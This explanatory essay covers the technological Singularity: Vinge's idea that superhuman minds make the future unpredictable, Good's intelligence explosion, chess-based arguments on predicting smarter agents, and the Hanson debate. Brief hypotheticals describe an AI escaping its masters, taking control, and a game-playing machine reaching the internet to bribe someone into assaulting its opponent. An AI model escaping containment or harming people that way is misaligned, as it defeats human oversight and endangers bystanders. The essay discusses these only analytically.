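# The technological Singularity as a limit on what futurists and novelists can predict

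## What is the Singularity, and why did novelists meet the problem first?

The technological Singularity is the hypothetical point at which technology creates minds more intelligent than any human, after which people's old ways of reasoning about the future stop working. Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), who taught mathematics at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction, named it in 1982. A "superhuman mind", meaning any intelligence that clearly exceeds the best human thinkers, might be a computer or a person with an enhanced brain.

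Vinge used "Singularity" more narrowly than the many people who now apply it to any period of very fast technical change. His claim concerned knowledge as much as machines. He held that people living before the Singularity cannot work out what the world will be like after it, and that science fiction writers met this problem first. How much of that is true depends on what exactly cannot be predicted, by whom, and how far ahead.

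### Singularities in mathematics and physics

In mathematics, the simplest kind of singularity is a point where a function has no value. Take 1/(T − t), where t is the date and T is a fixed future date. Ten years before T, the function equals 0.1. One year before, it equals 1, and about nine hours before, it equals roughly 1,000. At t = T, the formula divides by zero, so it has no value. After T, it gives negative numbers, which make no sense for most things people want to forecast.

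Something that grows exponentially, such as by doubling every 20 years, gets very large but is still finite on every date. In hyperbolic growth, such as 1/(T − t), the doubling time shrinks, because the value doubles whenever the remaining time halves. It doubles between 200 and 100 years before T, again by 50 years before, and again by 25. Infinitely many doublings fit in before T.

The human population grew in roughly this way for centuries. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted old population estimates to a curve very close to N = C/(T − t), with C at about 180 billion and T in late 2026. This gives 2.7 billion people for 1960, close to the real figure of about 3 billion, but 18 billion for ten years before T and 180 billion for one year before. They called their paper "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Gibbs (2026) explains in *Scientists predicted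 doomsday for November 13, 2026* that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. According to Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.*, von Foerster did not expect an infinite population.

When the day came, about 8 billion people were alive. A historian whom Gibbs interviewed dates the formula's first serious errors to around 1993, and a mathematical biologist says they arose because people chose to have fewer children, which von Foerster had not allowed for. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) refits the curve with newer data. It finds that the curve fits well from 1700 to 2000, with T at 2030, and that the population then falls below the curve as it approaches a peak of about 8.2 billion.

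So a singularity is a property of the formula, and nothing in the world has to become infinite. Some way before T, a cause that the formula leaves out takes over, and predicting what happens near T requires a different model. Vinge used the word for this limit on prediction. When Kelly (2010), in *Singular Visionary*, asked him about the point where a function "goes infinite", Vinge didn't discuss the infinity and said he had chosen the word because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

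Physicists use the word in a related way. *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines a spacetime singularity as a breakdown in the geometry of spacetime or in some other basic physical structure. Standard theory puts one at the center of a black hole. An article from the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that there "our ability to predict the future would break down". The center is surrounded by the event horizon, a boundary from inside which no light escapes. The horizon limits only what outsiders can observe, since a traveler who falls through can still see their surroundings, whereas at the singularity the theory itself fails for everyone.

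Vinge used both pictures. In print in 1983, he compared the Singularity to the center of a black hole. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he recalled thinking about how few kinds of information come out of a black hole, which describes its horizon. The difference matters because a horizon hides things only from people outside it. A friend in robotics once told Vinge that the future would not be unintelligible to someone "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", and that he intended to ride it. Vinge agreed that people who enhanced their own minds would understand what was going on, but told the interviewer that it would be unintelligible "to the likes of you and me".

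The metaphor doesn't fully support Vinge's claim, though. When von Foerster's formula failed, demographers could find out why and write a better one. Vinge thought no ordinary human could write, in advance, a formula that would hold after the Singularity. Nothing about 1/(T − t) implies this, so his claim needs a separate argument about why a smarter mind would be hard to predict.

### Von Neumann, Turing and Good

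John von Neumann, the mathematician who founded game theory and did early work on electronic computing, seems to have been the first to talk about technology in these terms. The evidence is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary in which his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. That progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form.

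The sentence doesn't mention intelligent machines. It comes right after von Neumann's remark that humanity might one day lose its curiosity about science and turn to other things. "Essential singularity" is also a technical term for a worse kind of point than the one in 1/(T − t). In any region around it, however small, the function comes arbitrarily close to every possible value. Ulam doesn't indicate whether von Neumann meant the term that strictly, but he does describe von Neumann's political forecasting as "a sort of analytic continuation". Analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined, and it can fail at singularities. Ulam says that most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War were right, but the calamity von Neumann thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

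Others had discussed thinking machines. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes the computing pioneer Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that such machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and at some stage take control. According to the same timeline, the British statistician I. J. Good described in 1959 the process he later named the intelligence explosion. The best-known version of his argument appeared in 1965, though it grew out of talks he gave in October 1962 and January 1963, according to a note by Good reproduced in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*.

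Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. His definition implies that the first machine could improve on human designs, but it does not settle how large each later improvement would be. If each generation had more difficulty designing the next, the series could level off.

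Vinge acknowledged both Good and von Neumann but distinguished his idea from theirs. He thought Good was right about the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anyone's tool. Von Neumann had expected ordinary progress to make the future unknowable. In a 2001 interview with the magazine Locus, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge said that for him the fundamental reason the future would be unknowable was that "technology creates something that is smarter than human". In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that without such an intelligence, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

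### A story that nobody could write

Vinge came to this subject as a young author with a story to sell. The magazine Analog published that story, "Bookworm, Run!", in March 1966. Its hero, Norman Simmons, is a chimpanzee whom surgery has made as intelligent as a human. According to Wikipedia's *Bookworm, Run!* article, experimenters have also linked his brain wirelessly to a computer.

The obvious sequel would have been about the first human being to get the same treatment. Vinge never wrote it, but he once tried something similar and sent it to John W. Campbell, the editor of Analog. Campbell's rejection began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge recounted this in his 1987 collection *True Names... and Other Dangers*, at least sixteen years after the letter, since Campbell died in 1971.

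Vinge could write the chimpanzee because Norman starts below the author's level of intelligence and rises to about that level, which the author knows from experience. A human with the same boost would start at the author's level and go somewhere the author has never been. Vinge wrote that he had tried "a straightforward extrapolation of technology" and found himself falling into an abyss. He concluded that a writer should keep such characters offstage, or show them only when something has diminished them.

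Other writers had probably felt the same difficulty earlier. The SF Encyclopedia's entry *Singularity* describes ways to avoid portraying a greater intelligence directly. Two of its examples, Poul Anderson's *Brain Wave* (1954) and Daniel Keyes's "Flowers for Algernon" (1959), predate Vinge's first sale, and each shows rising intelligence through a character who starts with very little of it. Anderson and Keyes may have had other reasons for that choice, since such characters are also easy to care about.

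### The wall across the future

Vinge came up with the name in 1982, sixteen years after Norman, while on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference with the AI researcher Marvin Minsky and the novelists Robert Sheckley and James Hogan. As he later told Lightspeed, he argued that people could understand the consequences of earlier inventions once they had happened, even though nobody had expected them. He said that Mark Twain, if brought to the present, could understand it in a day or two, but that no explanation would make a goldfish understand it. Superhuman intelligence would put people in the goldfish's position, and it struck Vinge, perhaps while he was still talking, that this was a little like a black hole.

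Vinge put the idea into print in January 1983, in a column of about 900 words for the magazine Omni. He calls it "My first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* on his website. The column, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction preserves in part, is already about fiction. Vinge wrote that we would soon create intelligences greater than our own, and that history would then pass through a transition as impenetrable as the center of a black hole. He said this prospect haunted some science fiction writers because it made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, and that to set a story more than a century ahead, "one needs a nuclear war in between".

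The joke about the war contains an argument about dates. Suppose superhuman minds arrive within decades, and people need a century or more to spread among the stars. Then, unless something such as a nuclear war has held technology back, any consistent story with starships takes place after the Singularity, among beings the author cannot describe. Vinge later told Strange Horizons that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilization that had not yet had its Singularity, and that modern space opera (adventure fiction on an interstellar scale) needed "almost fantastical assumptions" to get around this.

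Vinge gave the full statement in a paper for a NASA symposium in March 1993. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He expected one of them to succeed between 2005 and 2030. He based his expectation of a break in history on a comparison with evolution. Under natural selection, trials happen in the world and take generations, but humans can run them in their heads thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would differ from us as we differ from the lower animals, and they would use some of that speed to create still more intelligent minds.

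In the same paper he explained why novelists had noticed the problem. "Hard" science fiction keeps to known science and works out what it might lead to, and its writers' job is to tell "specific stories" about what technology could bring. He wrote that a growing number of them felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place the unimaginable millions of years away, but now their most careful extrapolations showed it arriving soon. Even empires confined to the solar system seemed to belong to beings beyond human understanding.

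Novelists met the problem first partly because they had to describe the future in detail. An economist can extend a growth curve to 2080 and stop, but a novelist who sets a book in 2080 has to decide what the characters do all day and who runs the place, and in hard science fiction has to justify those choices. Novelists also looked further ahead. Vinge told Salon (1999) that when he started out in the early 1960s, a writer could easily come up with things that "didn't happen for 20 or 30 years". A writer who looks that far ahead meets an obstacle decades before people who plan only a year or two out.

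Turing, von Neumann and Good, none of them novelists, had each reached some version of the idea before "Bookworm, Run!" appeared. Novelists were the first to meet it as a practical problem, because Vinge had a story he could not finish, whereas Good could publish his argument and go back to statistics. Vinge himself wrote only that "perhaps" the writers had felt the first concrete impact. Most of the evidence for this is his own testimony, and many of his colleagues went on writing about galactic empires.

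### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished two ways a mind can exceed ours. One, weak superhumanity, is a mind of human quality that runs faster. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. The prisoner would live through a year in about 32 seconds of the masters' time, and a thousand years in under nine hours. Vinge had no doubt that the prisoner would escape.

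Strong superhumanity, as Vernor Vinge used the term, is a mind of a higher kind than ours, which speed alone does not produce. He imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" He thought it plainly would not, and that minds might exist that surpass ours as ours surpass a dog's. He admitted that it was hard to say precisely what they would be like, but he expected them to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, so that parts of a self could be copied and merged. He called the age of such beings the Posthuman era. A posthuman is a being descended from humans, or made by them, whose abilities far exceed those of humans.

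A weakly superhuman mind does nothing that people could not do themselves with enough time. Its results might arrive much earlier, but a human reader could in principle follow them, so Campbell's verdict applies fully only to the strong kind. Vinge complained that many people who speculated about superintelligence assumed the weak kind without noticing. But his case for the strong kind rests on an analogy with dogs, which have no language or writing to carry an argument further than they can hold in their heads. The analogy assumes that there is another step of the same size above us, which is an open question.

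### Three schools

By the 2000s, people were using "Singularity" for several ideas. In a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, sorted them into three schools and identified a modest core claim and a strong one for each.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates he named |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when new technologies will arrive | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart and, with a question mark, Alvin Toffler |
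| Event horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then differ in kind from the past | To know what a superhuman mind would do you must be at least as smart, so the future after it is absolutely unpredictable | Vernor Vinge |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can build still smarter minds, which makes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence surges until it meets physical limits | I. J. Good, Yudkowsky himself |

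The core claims support one another. Accelerating change leads to improved human minds, which speed up change further. But the strong claims conflict. Yudkowsky's example was someone who predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. On the event horizon view, this is impossible because it requires outguessing a superhuman mind. On the intelligence explosion view, the curve is wrong because it reflects how fast human engineers make progress, and the engineers will no longer be human.

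The idea of an event horizon conflicts with the idea of an intelligence explosion, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. Good's followers predict that intelligence will rise steeply and stop only at physical limits, which is a fairly detailed forecast about the period after smarter-than-human minds appear. If that period is absolutely unpredictable, they have no basis for this forecast.

Yudkowsky identified the event horizon as the original meaning of "Singularity", and Vinge's remark to Kelly that things are "completely unknowable" fits the strong claim. Vinge's 1993 paper fits it less well. He based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is accelerating-change reasoning, although he used the trend only up to the Singularity. He also quoted Good's explosion with approval. After describing the opaque wall, he spent much of the paper on what might lie behind it,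 including merging selves, very long lives and uses that posthumans might find for human-level minds. He even recommended a method of guessing, which he would have had no reason to do if he believed that absolutely nothing could be known. He wrote that our "best guesses" about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity.

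## Why would a mind smarter than ours be hard to predict?

The usual argument that people cannot predict a smarter mind is about chess. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Suppose you could tell, for any position, exactly which move Deep Blue would make. You could make that move yourself, and you would then play as well as Deep Blue. In steps:

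1. Anyone who can predict Deep Blue's move in every position can make the same moves.
2. Anyone who makes the same moves as Deep Blue plays as well as Deep Blue.
3. You do not play as well as Deep Blue.
4. Therefore you cannot predict Deep Blue's move in every position.

*Vinge's Principle*, an article on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), states the general rule that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Deep Blue's programmers, for example, had to give up the ability to foresee its moves to build a program that played chess better than they did.

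Step 1 holds for decisions but not for physical feats. You may know exactly where a tennis champion will serve and still be unable to serve there yourself. So the principle applies to a mind that makes better choices than ours, but not one whose only advantage is having more robots.

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety. The chess argument rules out only predicting every move. A beginner can often tell that Deep Blue will recapture a piece, and someone who guessed nine of its moves in ten would not contradict any of the argument's four steps. The difference in strength would lie in the remaining tenth, and a few moves can decide a chess game.

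A reader of the Arbital article objected that people could predict Deep Blue exactly by working through its program with pencil and paper. In principle they could. According to *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue* (Foo, 2014), the machine could calculate 200 million possible moves a second. A person who checked one a second, without sleeping, would need more than six years to reproduce one second of that work, and over 1,100 years to reproduce three minutes. This person would be playing as well as Deep Blue, only extremely slowly, so the objection does not refute the article's argument. But it does limit the conclusion to what people can predict in the time they have. The same limit applies to weak superhumanity, where a mind is merely faster than ours. People could eventually reconstruct its decisions, but not in time to predict them.

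A stronger mind can predict a weaker one more easily than the reverse, but not with certainty. *Stopped Watches and Data Analytics* (2017) describes a model that gives odds for every move a human chess player might make. It uses the values that strong chess programs assign to the moves, plus a few numbers for the player's skill. Such programs are now "vastly stronger than all human players", according to *Four Data Science Curveballs*. Even with their help, an expanded version of the model gave almost no chance to some moves that players had actually made.

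### Predicting the result

We can still predict who will win. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city while a friend drives. He cannot predict a single turn, yet he is confident that they will reach the airport, and would be just as confident if they had set out from another part of town. He only needs to know that his friend wants to get him there, plans well enough and knows the city.

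Yudkowsky's chess example works the same way. He plays too weakly to tell Kasparov, a world champion, from an ordinary grandmaster he calls Mr. G. He can only guess the best move, so he would make the same guess whichever of them was about to play. His belief that Kasparov is better changes only the result he expects when the two play each other.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines its title term as being less sure of a smarter agent's actions while being more sure of what they will lead to. The article notes that this contradicts the idea that we can know nothing about beings smarter than ourselves.

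Chess ratings show how fast confidence in the result can grow. The Elo system, which most chess organizations use, predicts the average score per game, counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the Elo rating system, two equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. The stronger player's expected score rises to about 0.91 with a 400-point gap and about 0.99 with an 800-point gap. Over 100 games with an 800-point gap, the weaker player would expect to score about one point, perhaps from two draws. The weaker player is also very bad at predicting the stronger player's moves.

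When the gap in skill is small, nobody can be sure of the result either. Horgan, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, records that Deep Blue won the first game of its February 1996 match against Kasparov but lost the match 4–2. *Chess and Informatics* gives the score of their 1997 match as 3.5–2.5 to Deep Blue, or 0.58 points a game, which corresponds to an Elo gap of only about 60 points. Before that match, it would have been a mistake to forecast the winner confidently, but not to forecast confidently that Deep Blue would beat a casual player.

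A prediction of the result is also vague. "Deep Blue wins" is true of an enormous number of final positions, and you can be sure of losing without knowing which piece will checkmate you. That may be enough for someone placing a bet, but a novelist has to write what the smarter character actually does. This is why writers have their own version of the principle, Vinge's Law: a character cannot be much smarter than the author.

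### What a surprising move tells you

Being unsure what a clever player will do is different from being unsure how a die will land. Arbital shows why with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and you have no idea which it will choose, so you give each a 5% chance. These odds are well calibrated, meaning that things you call 5% likely happen 5% of the time, because Deep Blue will play exactly one of the 20. A second player, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your odds. On any given turn, you therefore give each move a 5% chance whichever player is moving.

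You should expect to lose to Deep Blue but beat RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using your odds for Deep Blue's next move. If you give 20 moves in each position equal odds and five of them are sound, RandomBlue has a one-in-four chance of playing a sound move, and about a one-in-a-million chance of playing ten in a row. You know that Deep Blue chooses moves for what they lead to, but your odds leave this out because you lack the computing power to follow every line of play to its end. If you had that power, you could work out Deep Blue's choice and put nearly 100% on it, and RandomBlue would play just like Deep Blue.

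If you give all 20 legal moves the same odds, no move is more surprising than another. But suppose you know a little chess, and one move seems to give away the queen for nothing, so you give Deep Blue a 1% chance of playing it. If RandomBlue, which picks moves at random, plays it, you should expect to win sooner than you thought. If Deep Blue plays it, you should expect to lose sooner, because Deep Blue's calculations rated it above the 19 others. You have probably missed something, and the worse the move looked to you, the more you have probably missed.

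Yudkowsky used an earlier version of this comparison, with a randomized Kasparov, in *Expected Creative Surprises*. One reader objected that the random player would never make dreadful moves if the odds were right, because you should give 0% to any move you are certain Kasparov would never make, such as giving away his queen in some position. This is correct, but a weak player can't be certain, and might give the move 1% in case the apparent blunder is a brilliant sacrifice. Kasparov can tell which it is, whereas the random player plays the move 1% of the time either way. If you give 1% to a real blunder on every turn, the random player has about a one-in-three chance of making at least one in 40 moves. Another reader pointed out that odds supplied by Kasparov himself would produce a very strong random player. The random player's results therefore measure how well the guesser understands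 chess.

A reader of *Belief in Intelligence* was unimpressed by predicting a result without the steps, since anyone can predict that a pinball will end up in the hole at the bottom, and nobody thinks gravity is intelligent. Another reader replied that the odds of each bounce are enough to work out that the ball will get there. But to work out that Kasparov will win, you need to know that he is trying to win, as well as the odds you would give to each of his moves.

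Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told Foo that a bug made the computer play a random move near the end of its first game against Kasparov in 1997, a game it was already losing. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic in the move. Andy Boyd, of the University of Houston, cites the writer Nate Silver's view that Kasparov took it for "a sign of superior intelligence". Kasparov resigned the second game in a position that he could have drawn. Campbell's theory is that Kasparov overestimated the machine and didn't look for a mistake.

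Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, told Foo that Kasparov called this ridiculous and said the random move had no effect on him. In Greengard's account, the damage came in the second game, when Deep Blue avoided a kind of trap that computers had always fallen for and played a very strong move instead. After that, Kasparov could not believe that it would let him escape with a draw. In both accounts, he overestimated Deep Blue. Trusting a surprising move makes sense against a program 800 points stronger than you, but Deep Blue had bugs and was only about as strong as Kasparov.

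### Unknown goals and simple games

The rules of chess set the players' goal, but elsewhere a forecaster has to find out what the goal is, and knowing that someone is skilled is of little help without it. If Yudkowsky's friend secretly wanted him to miss the flight, the friend's knowledge of the city would make that more likely. If Yudkowsky had no idea what his friend wanted, he could predict only that they would end up wherever his friend wanted. So if we don't know what a superhuman mind wants, the only confident prediction that Vingean uncertainty leaves us is that the mind will probably get what it wants.

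We can still predict some things about a smarter mind. Arbital suggests inferring an agent's goal from what it has brought about before, and mentions instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals require some of the same means, such as a supply of energy.

Another reader of *Belief in Intelligence* thought that Yudkowsky had made an ordinary fact sound strange, because if you set a thermostat to 20°C, you can predict the temperature of the room but not when the heating will come on. This is a fair point about predicting results from goals, but the thermostat's actions are hard to predict only because you don't know what the weather will do or how many people will come in. With Deep Blue, you can see the whole board but can't do the calculation needed to predict its moves.

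Unpredictability depends on who is doing the predicting. *Vingean Agency* raises the problem that this kind of agency "disappears when we look at it too closely", since an observer with enough computing power could follow each step and ignore the goal. *Relative Abstracted Agency* accepts this and arranges methods of prediction on a scale, from reasoning about what the target wants to simulating everything it does. A person trying to predict a superhuman mind would have to rely mostly on reasoning about what it wants, while another superhuman mind might be able to simulate more of what it does.

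The argument also fails in games simple enough for people to play perfectly. *Cognitive uncontainability* (Yudkowsky, 2015) gives the example of tic-tac-toe, where anyone who has learned the basic strategy can hold a perfect opponent to a draw. Step 3 is then false, because the human plays as well as the machine. A perfect checkers program can still surprise people because, although computers have solved the game, no one can keep the solution in their head.

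Yudkowsky adds that every game takes place inside a much more complicated world, so a machine's options could extend far beyond the moves of the game. For example, a tic-tac-toe machine might find a way to use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

He calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in some domain if we cannot hold all its possible strategies in our minds and cannot say precisely what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable to a novice in its choice of moves but not in its physical actions, since the novice knows that it won't knock over the pieces. An uncontainable agent doesn't have to be smarter than us overall. A less capable program can surprise people if it searches among options that they find hard to think about, so a strange move is weak evidence of a superior mind.

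Some strategies would make no sense to us even if we saw them in advance. Yudkowsky calls this strong cognitive uncontainability, and his example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. They would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces of a room, but they would not recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a good idea, because they would not know the facts that make it work. Deep Blue's opponents, by contrast, knew all the rules of chess, and experts could study its games afterwards. Still, the person in the 11th century could feel the cold air once someone switched the air conditioner on, and could probably learn how it works from a patient teacher.

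### Goldfish and insects

Vinge expected that we could no more understand superhuman minds than a goldfish could understand human life, even with a teacher. Vinge's Principle doesn't establish this, because it is only about whether we can predict a smarter agent's exact moves. We might still understand those moves afterward, just as many people can follow a proof they could never have found.

In 1998, the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of the Singularity. Hanson explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that people discussing the Singularity tended to cover too many ideas to examine any one properly. Thirteen of those invited commented, including the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin. I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky were among those who did not. Vinge replied to the comments, and for two weeks in September anyone could join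 the discussion on the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped technology would take humans beyond their present limits.

Hanson's own objection was that humans have already crossed the threshold that matters. He had given an early form of it on the list that July. Hanson (1998) wrote in *Incomprehensible Minds* that the picture of a superintelligence as far above us as we are above ants suggests "a terrible failing of our sciences of mind". Those sciences have produced concepts that cover humans, animals and computers, and we can use them to imagine many possible minds and ask which ones someone would find worth building. The important future minds would be incomprehensible only if the concepts that mattered most were ones no human could grasp. Hanson doubted that such concepts exist, because human language and computation seem to be general tools. With enough people and enough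 time, he thought, "we can compute and understand just about anything important". He expected foresight to fade gradually into "a fog of possibilities" rather than end abruptly.

If he is right, Vinge was wrong to place goldfish, humans and posthumans at even intervals on one scale. A human who meets a posthuman has a language and can ask questions, whereas a goldfish has no language in which anyone could explain a bank loan to it.

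Damien Sullivan, whom Hanson was answering, had made the point in terms of computing. According to the Church–Turing thesis, one simple kind of machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, given enough time and memory. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can do everything that machine does. So if a superintelligence is a computer program, such a person could compute anything it can. Sullivan thought it somewhat incoherent to rely on this thesis to build an AI and then expect the AI to exceed the limit it implies.

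This is close to the objection about working through Deep Blue by hand, and it has the same weakness. A clerk who spent 1,100 years on the arithmetic would know which move came out at the end, but might still not understand why it was good. Hanson's mention of "enough of us" is a better reply, because groups of people understand many things that no member understands alone. Sullivan later cited the Boeing 747, which supposedly no single person fully understands. But groups are slow, and Hanson's argument depends on "enough time". If superhuman minds changed the world faster than people could study it, our general abilities, though real, would be of little use. Hanson admitted that he had been seduced by the "apparent generality" of human abilities.

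Hal Finney (1998), another member of the list, accepted the comparison with lower animals but argued that it supports the opposite conclusion. He wrote that insects' failure to understand us proves little, because they probably do not understand anything. A fairer test is whether an insect's built-in model of the world works as well on humans as on other things. By that standard, insects do reasonably well. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, and it is right to treat us as a possible threat, since some humans do try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have thrived alongside people, often at our expense. None of these insects predicts much of what we do, but they predict the parts that matter to them, at the level of detail they can handle. Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some simple aspects of posthuman behavior while missing most of what posthumans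 think.

His argument counts against the claim that we could know nothing at all, but it gives less reassurance about how much we would know. Natural selection fitted insects to their surroundings over a very long time, and the species that live in our houses are the ones whose instincts happened to suit houses. Those instincts gave cockroaches no way to anticipate insecticide. People would meet the first superhuman minds without generations of experience with them. Unlike cockroaches, however, people can reason about something before it arrives, which brings the question back to Hanson's threshold.

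### Vinge's concession

Vinge wrote that people in his earlier conversations had mostly doubted that machines could ever equal humans. Hanson's group more often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. The strong version of that claim is that nothing useful can be known in advance about a world with superhuman minds. The mild version is that progress in such a world would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

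Vinge retreated to the mild claim, which he called "still very credible". He said he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels in a general way, though perhaps slowly. His intuition still favored the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed view, similar to Hanson's, increasingly plausible.

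He explained how that view might turn out to be right. Consciousness is probably a small part of what goes on in a person's brain, and we depend on the rest for things like creativity. A superhuman might have the same structure on a larger scale, with a conscious part no deeper than a human's and an unconscious part that coordinated vast amounts of information and passed up the results. It would be like a person with "extraordinarily good 'intuition'", which Vinge found "fairly imaginable". It would also fit Vinge's Principle, since someone could understand what kind of mind this was and still be unable to guess what it would intuit next.

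Hanson complained that the word "unknowable" was stopping intelligent people from thinking past a certain point, and that Vinge's fans rebuked those who tried. He asked Vinge to rebuke the fans. Vinge answered only that he liked to speculate about superhumans himself, and that if they arrived gradually, speculating about them would be "a matter of life and death". He attached an essay he had written in 1996. It called the posthuman world "beyond human knowing" in one sense and then described it. He imagined billions of linked minds, many of them superhuman, that would merge to work on a hard problem and then split up again. He took the idea from bacteria, which swap genes across species, and from companies, whose knowledge often outlives them.

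This essay is hard to reconcile with the most literal form of the strong claim. *Re: The Singularity*, a message posted to the Extropians list that July, distinguished failing to predict how things will turn out from failing to imagine the possibilities. The first is ordinary, since people in 1798 could not predict 1898 either. The writer thought Vinge was worried about the second, but Vinge kept imagining possibilities. He had no good way to choose between them, and he acknowledged that the scenarios in his replies were inconsistent with one another.

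On September 16 Vinge told the list that his point came down to the plausibility of superhuman intelligence and the mild claim. Hanson conceded with "O.K. Uncle," but complained that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". This slightly understates the mild claim, because Vinge was also predicting that these changes would be harder to understand than railways or computers had been. But he had not said how much harder, or how anyone would measure it, so critics had little to test.

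Three days later Vinge used the old analogy again, writing that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee, "or a goldfish", with a smiley. The choice of animal greatly changes the claim, because a chimpanzee in a zoo can learn which keeper is careless with the door, while a goldfish may learn little more than when to expect food.

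## Would accelerating change hide the future without smarter minds?

Vinge thought that if technology kept changing faster but nobody built a superhuman mind, people would get a glut of riches and no Singularity. Von Neumann seems to have thought that ordinary progress was heading for one anyway. Forecasters in such a world would have to predict only other humans, not minds smarter than their own. New discoveries, chaos and the speed of change would still make prediction hard. Of these, only speed could produce anything like a particular date beyond which prediction fails, and only under a strong assumption.

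### Tomorrow's discoveries

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that nobody can predict the future course of history, "for strictly logical reasons". By historicism he meant theories, such as Marxism, that claim to have found the laws by which history unfolds. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument in five steps, which come to this:

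1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. No rational or scientific method can tell us how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore we cannot predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do for societies what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicism, which needs such a theory, fails.

The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper's reason for it was that if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, an essay on Popper's book, gives the example of the internet. Anyone in 1957 who had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work would already have made the discovery. You must make a discovery to predict it exactly, just as, in the argument about Deep Blue, you must be able to play its moves to predict them exactly. But here the people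 we cannot predict are no smarter than we are and have just had more time.

McDonough cites Thomas Malthus's forecast as one that failed this way. Malthus warned that population would outgrow the food supply and cause mass starvation, but he could not know what people would later learn about growing food. Marx had a further problem, because his books added to what people knew. Capitalists could read his account of capitalism's weaknesses and do something about them.

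Popper thought some social predictions were possible, including conditional forecasts that certain things will happen under certain conditions. McDonough suggests that an economist who knows the state of the economy could forecast what a particular tax cut will do to growth over the next 12 months. Popper's argument rules out forecasts only to the extent that new knowledge might affect what happens.

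Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that step 2 is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but don't know now, then we don't know it now. By the same reasoning, a professor could tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody knows the answers to questions they don't know the answers to, but this doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article accepts that unforeseen discoveries have shaped the past and will probably shape the future, but it bases this on experience rather than logic.

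The article also mentions a more common objection, that we can sometimes foresee a discovery in outline. In the early 20th century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. This objection matters more to a forecaster than the point about definitions, because an outline may be enough to work out some of the consequences, although Popper's argument is strongest against anyone who needs the details.

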